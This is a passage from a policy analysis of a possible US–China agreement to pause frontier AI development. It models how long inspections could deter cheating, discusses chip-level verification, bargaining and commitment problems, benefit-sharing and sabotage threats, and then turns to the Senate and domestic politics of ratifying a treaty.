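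| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the deal after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Since the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the deal. The pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan set out to test, would last five years.

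The date moves a good deal when the terms change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The victim needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

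With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation lasts for almost all of the proposed 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In Gan's simulation it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, and a cut of that size raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more to prevent it. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the benefit remains unless this adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

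A follower that is six months behind in capability but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no deal can start at the original cost. American chip controls would therefore make a pause easier to police, because they slow the follower's research. But a follower that is far behind also has more reason to refuse a pause, as the previous section showed. Gan's main example leaves out this effect by giving each country half the control in a contested race. If the leader would instead get 60 per cent of the control, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the deal lasts only to month 2.9.

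Gan presents all these values as illustrative and says the figures for survival and control are not based on evidence. Those figures strongly affect how long cooperation lasts. If both countries valued control at 6 instead of 4, the same formulas would end cooperation at about month 12. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the deal may end at month 12.4.

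In the models of the previous section, more fear of catastrophe made restraint easier, but it can also make a state too frightened to punish a rival that breaks the deal. The risk from a contested race is 40 per cent in the game and 80 per cent in Gan's simulation of the same scenario. At 80 per cent, a government that discovered a breakout would rather go on waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the deal then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where the simulated race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat works from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the deal expires almost at once.

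The dates also depend on the game's rule that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still be first to reach AI better than human experts in every field. The deadline therefore applies only if a temporary lead is worth having in itself.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact number of months. In every variant where the victim had some time to respond at the start, it had less after two years. A treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the catch-up time at 12 months, but it would be much harder to sign because cloud companies would have to stop expanding their ordinary business too.

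### The secrets that inspection gives away

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat inspectors' budgets as negligible and study what the inspectors learn.

In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. The more the first state opens up, the more likely the second is to detect a violation, and detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. But open sites also reveal weak defences and other military secrets. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces, using what it has learned, than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating lies below that point.

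If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state could allow enough inspection that its rival would almost certainly catch a violation, and both would avoid the cost of an arms race. Distrust alone therefore does not explain why arms control is rare. Inspection can also expose secrets, and this problem is worst when they are kept in the same place as the restricted activity, or when that activity looks like a permitted one.

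Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow ships that took years to build. They could not agree on limits for aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and Britain resisted inspections that might have distinguished civilian from military production, partly to hide how dangerously low its military stocks had run. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

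The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the problem in two ways. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible without inspectors. Mobile missiles were harder to see. In talks on the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that they could not accept them at home. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors access to selected sites. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that they might miss some violations.

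START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, shows that rivals can accept inspection of even their most important arms. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, START I combined satellites and other remote surveillance with inspections similar to those a state can demand when it suspects a violation. A 1989 American government assessment, cited by Gan, separated three questions: what information the United States could collect, how much a given violation would matter strategically, and whether countermeasures would be ready in time (the response window). A government that asks these questions can tolerate some undetected cheating, provided that it detects dangerous violations early enough.

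An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences similarly argues that American verification and timely responses helped prevent Russia, which has violated several arms agreements, from gaining a clear military advantage. But a country can withdraw its consent to inspection. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a successor treaty, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

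### What AI inspectors would see

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a frontier data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide and slow to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start now by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. This would reveal how much compute a country has and where it is. A government that fears sabotage or air strikes might see this as handing over a list of targets, though the largest sites are probably visible by satellite anyway.

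Finding out what the chips are doing is more intrusive. An inspector can examine a missile without being able to take it, but an inspector with full access to a training run could copy the code or even the finished model. The same data centre may also serve paying customers and government agencies, so one visit could expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be hardest in this situation. These risks also give some weight to Chatham House's view that Beijing cannot accept inspections this intrusive.

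American companies would probably object as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. It suggests limiting AI inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The draft superintelligence treaty would require its inspection agency to protect commercial secrets, and Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything but report only whether a state is complying. Both measures help only if states trust the inspectors.

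Technical solutions are meant to work like the sensor at the missile factory, checking one narrow fact and hiding the rest. One that Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to limit how much data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run spread over many sites, and no inspector would need to read any code. Another is to rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, which they would first have to build. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of further research, though physical access can often substitute for them. Until the methods are ready, states would have to reveal more of their secrets to get the same assurance.

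Research on better algorithms is far harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a serious programme would eventually need bigger and more visible tests. By then, however, its better algorithms might let it finish sooner, leaving others less time to respond, much as extra chips would.

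Inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher counts 28 ways to check a ban on research, including interviews, international search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers and resident auditors in AI companies. The number of people to watch is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands, but few governments would want foreign inspectors reading their best engineers' messages. Whistleblower schemes would intrude less, because they rely on insiders to come forward and do not give foreigners a standing right of entry. Stronger inspection powers have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no member has ever done so. Governments may have accepted this power easily partly because they did not expect anyone to use it.

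Even full access to a model might not settle whether it is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Governments are therefore more likely to sign limits on large amounts of compute than limits on research or dangerous capabilities. Compute limits are the safest agreement to join, but they are incomplete because algorithms can still improve.

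### Rules built into chips

Some engineers hope to make cheating impossible, not just detectable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could prove what the chip had been doing to other countries, which would retaliate if there had been a breach. Or it could enforce common rules directly, for instance by blocking the training of models above a certain size. Changing those rules would require signatures from all or most member states.

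Automatic enforcement looks safer, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement relying on proof alone would probably be more stable. Their test is how much a state gains by being the first to defect. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race *U*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first defector otherwise wins with probability *p*, defection does not pay as long as

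*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (*U* = 1.5) and *d* = 10 per cent, a state should keep the agreement unless defecting first would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If victory is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

When an agreement relies on proof of compliance, each country can run anything on its chips as soon as it discovers a breach, so the first defector gains little and *p* stays near one half. When the rules are built into the chips, a state that secretly bypassed them could run anything while its rivals were still restricted, and the rivals might need months to remove the restrictions. In Gan's game, a one-month delay in restarting made cooperation end four months earlier.

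The ability to respond quickly makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because both countries would hold large stocks of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race. Built-in rules would also be better if a few hours of violations could bring decisive victory, which Aarne and Petrie consider implausible at present. Their model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie accept that this preference could make defection more tempting.

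The same inequality applies to the decision to join. A leader that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race, and values winning at 1.5, should sign only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above one in six. If it puts the risk lower, it would want something extra in return for signing.

### Penalties and false alarms

So far the only punishment for cheating has been that the other side resumes the race. A treaty could add penalties, such as fines or the loss of access to chips and markets. Heavier penalties deter more cheating, but they can also keep honest states out, because monitoring is sometimes wrong and a state that keeps its word may be punished anyway. This problem doesn't arise in Gan's game, where every finding is true by assumption.

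Suppose a penalty *F* is the only sanction, and inspectors catch a cheater 30 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time. With Gan's payoffs, and leaving aside the cost of monitoring, cheating is worth 3.2 − 0.3*F*, complying is worth 2.5 − 0.05*F*, and staying out is worth 1.0. A penalty of at least 2.8 deters cheating, and states will join as long as it does not exceed 30. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest states 20 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be between 7 and 7.5. Much above that rate, any penalty heavy enough to deter cheating is too heavy for honest states to accept. Better detection and fewer false accusations widen the range of workable penalties, while a larger penalty only gets closer to the point where states refuse to join.

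False alarms could be common under an AI treaty because banned training and permitted work run on the same chips, and chips can go missing through theft or poor records as well as deliberate diversion. A government deciding whether to sign would make its own estimate of the error rate, and if it expected its rival to influence the inspectors, it would arrive at a higher figure than the treaty's designers did.

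## Who gains and who keeps the lead

Two governments can fear the same catastrophe and trust the inspectors, yet still refuse to sign a slowdown agreement because its terms affect how strong each will be afterwards. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival rather than in total.

In 1988 Joseph Grieco wrote the concern as a formula. A state's satisfaction with a deal is

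*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the gap. Suppose a slowdown would leave the United States 5 better off and China 10. An American government with *k* = 1 would be indifferent (5 − 5 = 0), and one that minded the gap any more would turn down a deal that benefited it.

Robert Powell objected in 1991 that states have no fixed preference for being ahead. He argued that they mind a rival's gain when the rival could later use it against them, and much less when war would be too damaging to be a real option. By this test, AI is a hard case for cooperation, because a state could use a lead in it to put military and economic pressure on others. Small differences could also grow quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year with the help of AI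 while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

### The room for a deal

Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rivals nearly always have a deal available that both would prefer to a fight. Suppose two players can either agree on how to split $100 or fight for all of it, with each paying $20 to fight and having an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting is wasteful, and the puzzle is why states so often fail to agree on a deal within it.

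Fearon found two main reasons why states go to war instead of making a deal. States hide how strong or determined they are, because a successful bluff brings better terms. And some deals fail because one side will have good reason to break them later, which he calls a commitment problem. A declining state may go to war even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was strong enough to ignore it. Powell (2006) later traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, and advanced AI could cause such shifts.

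In an invented example, control of advanced AI is worth 100, the leader would win a race with probability 0.7, and racing destroys 10 per cent of the value through accidents, waste and conflict. Racing is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 to the leader and 0.3 × 90 = 27 to the follower. A deal to slow down saves the 10 that racing would destroy, so both sides gain if the leader's share of the 100 is between 63 and 73.

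Now suppose the follower catches up during the pause and asks for new terms. With even chances of winning, the follower could get 45 by racing, so the leader can keep at most 55. A leader that foresees this will refuse to sign, because it can get 63 by racing today. The deal fails even though neither side has lied or misjudged anything.

If racing destroys 30 per cent of the value, the result changes.

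| | Racing destroys 10% | Racing destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Least the leader will accept now | 63 | 49 |
| Least the follower will accept now | 27 | 21 |
| Most the leader can keep after parity | 55 | 65 |
| Can the leader sign? | No | Possibly |

In general, let *p* be the leader's chance of winning now, *q* its chance after the pause and *d* the share of the value that racing destroys. The leader can sign only if

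*d* ≥ (*p* − *q*) / (1 + *p* − *q*)

which comes to about 17 per cent here. That is the most favourable case for the leader, because it assumes that the leader drives the hardest possible bargain after parity. If the two would simply split the value evenly at that point, racing has to destroy about 29 per cent.

A shared danger therefore helps in proportion to its size, and a small one may not be enough. But the two sides do not have to agree on how large it is. Suppose the leader puts the loss from racing at 10 per cent and the follower puts it at 30. The leader needs 63, and after parity it could keep up to 65, because the follower would accept 35 to avoid a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model one sceptical government was enough to prevent a pause, whereas here the more frightened side can offer the sceptic a larger share. It would rather not give up that share, so it has a reason to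 hide how frightened it is.

### Catching up or containment

The same problem underlies the main objection to a US–China slowdown. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for about a decade of jointly inspected restraint, would make AI research public, so Chinese developers could learn what American ones know. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". He thinks better verification does not help while one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

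The example supports the American half of this objection more than the Chinese half. If a treaty froze the lead, the follower would keep a 30 per cent chance of winning a race, worth 27, so it should accept a share of 30 instead. It would still have good reason to refuse if it expected to catch up, or if its share consisted of promises it did not believe. A follower that expects to have an even chance by the time the race is decided needs a share of 45. The leader needs 63, so together they need 108, which is more than there is to divide.

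Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, thinks Chinese leaders probably expect their position to improve over time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says they will probably not want a deal while they believe this and do not take the loss of control over AI seriously. He expects them to realise eventually that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead. He leans towards thinking that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead finds it easier to think that things are going well.

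Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but warns that its collapse would leave China stronger. Before the deal, the United States would have 80 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 8 per cent. By 2040 their shares would be 35 and 20 per cent, and China would also know the best algorithms. If a race then began, China's industrial strength might well help it win, and Forethought thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. Forethought still thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like versions that better preserve today's balance.

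Plan A tries to limit the damage by making each side able to destroy the data centres that the other builds during the deal. If the deal broke down, destroying them would return compute roughly to its earlier distribution. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to act, and doing so would cut its own compute from about half of America's to a tenth. Destroying chips would also leave each side's knowledge of algorithms intact.

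Kokotajlo accepts that publishing the algorithms is a serious concession to China, and says this is partly why China might sign. He replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute, which the deal would partly lock in, and that negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides were satisfied. If racing destroys 10 per cent of the value, the leader can accept terms that lower its chance of winning from 70 per cent to as low as 59 per cent. Such terms would let China catch up part of the way. But nobody knows how many extra chips make up for a published algorithm, and negotiators on each side would have strong reasons to dispute the number.

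Some influential Americans reject any trade that lets rivals partly catch up in exchange for a less damaging race. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America's task is largely to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". A government that takes this view would accept partial catch-up only if the damage from racing were very large.

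### Paying states to hold back

If a deal gives one side too little, the other can offer benefit-sharing, which means giving money, or access to models or compute, in return for joining or complying. Advocates argue that this could serve American interests by bringing allies into a coalition that accepts common safety rules and keeps dangerous systems from spreading. They say it could also protect the American lead. Washington might offer Taiwan stronger protection in return for secure chip supplies, or offer rivals defensive technology if they stopped their riskiest work. With its lead more secure, it could then slow down and test its own systems. Advocates cite the Marshall Plan as a precedent, because the United States gained stronger allies and new markets by helping to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War.

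Plan A would offer third countries data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI on its own. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to use their positions in the supply chain to bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. He is probably right, since ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch considerable bargaining power. Whatever these countries obtain has to come out of the gains that the United States and China would otherwise divide.

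Access to American models is an obvious incentive, and Washington could limit what it shared. It could offer models one to three generations old, narrow ones built for medicine, or remote access that it could monitor, slow down or cut off. These limits make sharing safer for Washington but give other states less reason to sign. A state that closes its own frontier programme will want something that nobody can switch off, such as a copy of the model's weights or a veto over how the leader uses its systems. Advocates of benefit-sharing call this power-sharing. It may be the only offer that would persuade Beijing, but it also lowers the leader's chance of winning a later race, which is why the leader refused in the first place.

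The follower may also doubt that the leader will keep a promise of future benefits. Suppose the follower stops for good while the leader carries on and promises it a share afterwards. In the example, the leader can offer at most 37 without doing worse than it would by racing. The follower could get 27 by racing, so it should accept only if it is at least 73 per cent confident that the leader will keep the promise. Treaties, inspections and a good record can raise that confidence because states normally face penalties for breaking promises. But superintelligence might let its owner escape any penalty, and a rival that expects this has no reason to believe the promise, even if the government making it is sincere.

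Paying part of the money in advance helps, because a follower that is only 50 per cent confident of being paid should accept if it receives 17 of the 37 before it stops. But the follower could take the advance and then restart its programme, so the leader would want to pay in instalments. States could also deposit money with a neutral third party, which would give it to the injured side after a breach. Rewards for slowing down can also tempt other states to speed up first so that they can claim them.

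The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known exchange of access for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, which suggests that access can persuade states to accept restraint if they are far from the frontier or have a powerful ally to protect them. It did not persuade India, Israel and Pakistan, which stayed out. India's nuclear test of 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so access to civilian technology can also help a state gain military power.

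The United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side of that bargain, since both kept their nuclear weapons and wanted other states not to have them. The treaty is therefore a better guide to how smaller states would respond to an AI agreement than to how China would. Kokotajlo points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that an AI system that might escape control is far more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear arsenal. If governments come to believe this, they will see more to lose from racing and have more room for a deal than their predecessors had over nuclear weapons.

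The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used payments and trade restrictions to make joining more attractive. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to cover their added costs. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified.

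Trade measures could also address the commitment problem. If the follower lost 8 in trade by reopening the deal after parity, racing would be worth 37 to it instead of 45, and the leader could keep the 63 it needs. But the ozone treaty was easier because replacing a refrigerant gave no country power over another, and experts could estimate the cost. The United States has also already used part of this threat by restricting China's access to chips, though it can still offer to lift those restrictions.

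### Chip controls and the order of concessions

Relief from export controls is one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing clearly wants. Friedman lists conditional relief among the limited steps that could be worth taking. But more chips would make China more powerful, and in Gan's model a follower with more chips is harder to deter from cheating. China would also keep the chips it had bought if the deal failed. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres would be easier to reverse, but would be worth less to Beijing for that reason.

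The United States can trade relief from chip export controls for Chinese concessions only while the controls are in place. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Lifting controls for commercial reasons brings no Chinese concession in return, and companies that profit from the sales will resist any attempt to restore them.

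Kokotajlo thinks the chip export controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far. He worries more about smuggling than about the resentment the controls cause in China, which some people blame. If even Beijing does not know where all the smuggled chips are, it cannot prove it has no secret project, so a deal both sides want could fail. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

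The Baruch Plan shows what can happen when neither side will make the first concession. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities and could punish violators without any great power having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before the controls. The American proposal required Soviet leaders to open their country and halt their programme while their rival was still armed, and the Soviet one required Washington to disarm before anyone could check what Moscow was building. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

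Here the follower had less reason to settle. Soviet leaders could expect to build a bomb within a few years, so their position would improve without a deal. China may see its position in AI the same way.

Smaller steps can make the order matter less. In the example, the leader needs 63 and can keep only 55 after parity, so the follower has to hand over at least 8 along the way, perhaps through secure supplies of rare earths. Suppose it hands over 2 before each of four steps, and each step lowers the leader's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. The follower has a reason to continue the transfers because every step adds 4.5 to what it could get by racing. If it stopped after the first step, the leader would have lost only 2.5, far less than it would risk in a single exchange.

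Fearon saw a similar device in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack. Such steps work best when a state can stop or reverse them. China could halt a programme without dismantling it, and the United States could rent out computing power a month at a time. Publishing research cannot be reversed, because the other side keeps what it has learned, so a treaty that began by making algorithms public would have the United States make its least reversible concession first.

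### Sabotage as a fallback

What a state demands from a deal depends on what it can do without one. The United States can keep racing, with far more chips than China, or tighten its controls. China can race, keep learning from American models, or try to stop the American project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state bidding for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes the situation and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions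 to Plan A*, describes that plan's destruction clause as a version of MAIM.

A believable threat of sabotage makes a deal more likely and improves the follower's terms. Suppose the threat lowers the leader's chance of winning to 55 per cent and raises the loss caused by racing to 30 per cent. The leader will then accept as little as 38.5, compared with 63 before, while the follower's minimum rises from 27 to 31.5. The leader could keep up to 65 after the follower catches up, so that prospect no longer stops the leader from signing.

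The threat becomes dangerous if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose racing destroys only 10 per cent, and whichever side attacks first adds 10 percentage points to its own chance. The leader could get 72 by striking first and the follower 36. These add up to 108, so any division of 100 would leave at least one side tempted to attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out peace by itself. More often it narrows the bargaining range, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

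Sabotage is also hard to use in bargaining because it depends on secrecy. A follower that had broken into American data centres could not prove it without showing the Americans what to repair. Washington might still believe it had a 70 per cent chance of winning while Beijing put its own chance at 45 per cent. If racing destroyed 10 per cent of the gains, Washington would demand 63 per cent of the total and Beijing 40.5 per cent. Those demands add up to slightly more than there is to share, and each government would think the other was bluffing.

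The signal for retaliation is less clear than with nuclear weapons. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts may disagree about whether a training run is a bid for dominance. A state could also attack for other reasons. If its economy depended less on AI than its rival's, it might gain from a general destruction of data centres and use a supposedly dangerous training run as a pretext. Better defences would make such attacks less tempting, but they would also weaken the follower's position year by year. A follower that saw its threat weakening would have reason to carry it out early, much as German leaders in 1914 had reason to fight before Russia grew stronger.

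## What the United States government would accept

In the previous section's bargaining examples, the United States had a single minimum set of terms it would accept. In practice, a president who agreed on terms with Beijing would also have to win over senators, agencies and companies, some of which would want better terms than the president did.

### Two negotiations at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this situation in 1988 as a two-level game. A leader negotiates at the same time with a foreign government and with the people at home whose consent the deal needs. The deals that would get this consent make up the leader's win-set, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Consent can be informal, as when a president needs the cooperation of companies that could delay new rules in court for years.

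In the earlier example, where racing destroys 10 per cent of what is at stake, a president who puts the American chance of winning at 70 per cent should accept any American share of at least 63 out of 100, and China could accept an American share of up to 73. Suppose the deal also needs the vote of a senator who puts the American chance at 80 per cent. She will want at least 72, so the range of possible deals shrinks from ten points to one. If she puts the chance above about 81 per cent, she will reject every deal that China could accept.

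A small win-set can help a negotiator. The president can truthfully tell Beijing that he would settle for 65 but the Senate would not. Hardliners at home therefore improve the terms a country gets, up to the point where they make agreement impossible. Putnam also distinguished breaking a deal on purpose from involuntary defection, in which a government signs in good faith and then fails to get consent at home. Inspectors offer no protection against involuntary defection, so before conceding anything Beijing would have to judge whether an American president could get that consent.

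Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Leaders can reward the coalition with private goods that only its members enjoy, such as contracts and tax breaks, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as security.

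Suppose a leader can either sign an AI agreement that makes everyone safer, worth 3 units to each person, or reject it and divide 60 units of favours among the coalition that the leader depends on. In a coalition of 10, each member would get 6 units of favours and prefer no agreement. In a coalition of 100, each would get only 0.6 and prefer the agreement. With 20 members, the two options are worth the same to each. Leaders who depend on many people should therefore be more willing to provide safety.

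An American president needs tens of millions of votes, so the theory seems to predict that he would favour an agreement. But voters may also regard victory over China as a public good, and the theory does not predict which they will prefer. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argued elsewhere that leaders with large coalitions try harder to win wars, because they are likely to lose their jobs if defeated. A president who saw AI as a war with China might then race harder than an autocrat would. Clarke and Stone also disputed the statistical evidence for the theory, arguing in 2008 that key results do not hold after properly controlling for how democratic a country is.

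President Trump cannot run again in 2028, so voters have less influence over him than the theory assumes. Party allies and donors may count for more. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist campaigning for a US–China treaty, has drawn the same conclusion and is trying to reach about a dozen people who could sway Trump, among them Vice President JD Vance, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. He believes most of them are privately uneasy about the AI race, but he infers this from their articles and videos, and he is raising money for the campaign.

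Putnam's theory better explains why a signed agreement might fail at home, while selectorate theory better explains why a president might never propose one.

### Who else has to agree

Only the president can negotiate for the United States, and Congress cannot force him to. Congress can hold hearings, pass its own laws and refuse to pay for inspections.

The security agencies don't vote on treaties, but senators rely on them to judge whether cheating would be detected. The agencies also have their own plans for frontier AI. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November 2026, and the official in charge described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will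 use a secret benchmark to decide which systems count as frontier models. The underlying order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also directs officials to help government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get such models for cyber defence. Foreign inspectors in an American AI company would be close to systems the government relies on, so the agencies would have good reason to object.

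Even a ratified treaty might not stop an American company from training a model. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the country internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The president cannot make such a treaty enforceable in those courts alone. A cap on training would probably need such a law, which would give the House of Representatives a vote as well.

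States cannot make treaties, and a federal treaty or law would override conflicting state rules. But state laws can still get companies used to oversight. Colorado, California and New York have passed AI laws, and the architects of the Colorado and California laws won seats in the House in November 2026. Republicans in Congress had earlier tried to suspend all state AI laws for ten years. If they had succeeded, the federal government would have had less domestic regulation to build an international agreement on.

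### The 34th senator

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Thirty-four opponents are then enough to block it, so negotiators have to satisfy the 34th most reluctant senator, even if a majority already supports the treaty.

PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported that Republicans lost the Senate in the November elections. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of its 100 seats, up from 47, and at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republican votes in the new Senate, compared with 20 in the old one.

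Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law. That takes a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying bills indefinitely. A president can make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | Republican senators needed in 2027 if all Democrats agree | How a later president can leave |
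|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and 67 senators | 11 | Usually alone, by giving notice |
| Law passed by both houses | President, House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | 4 | Perhaps alone, but the law still binds companies until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | President | None | Alone, after any notice period |

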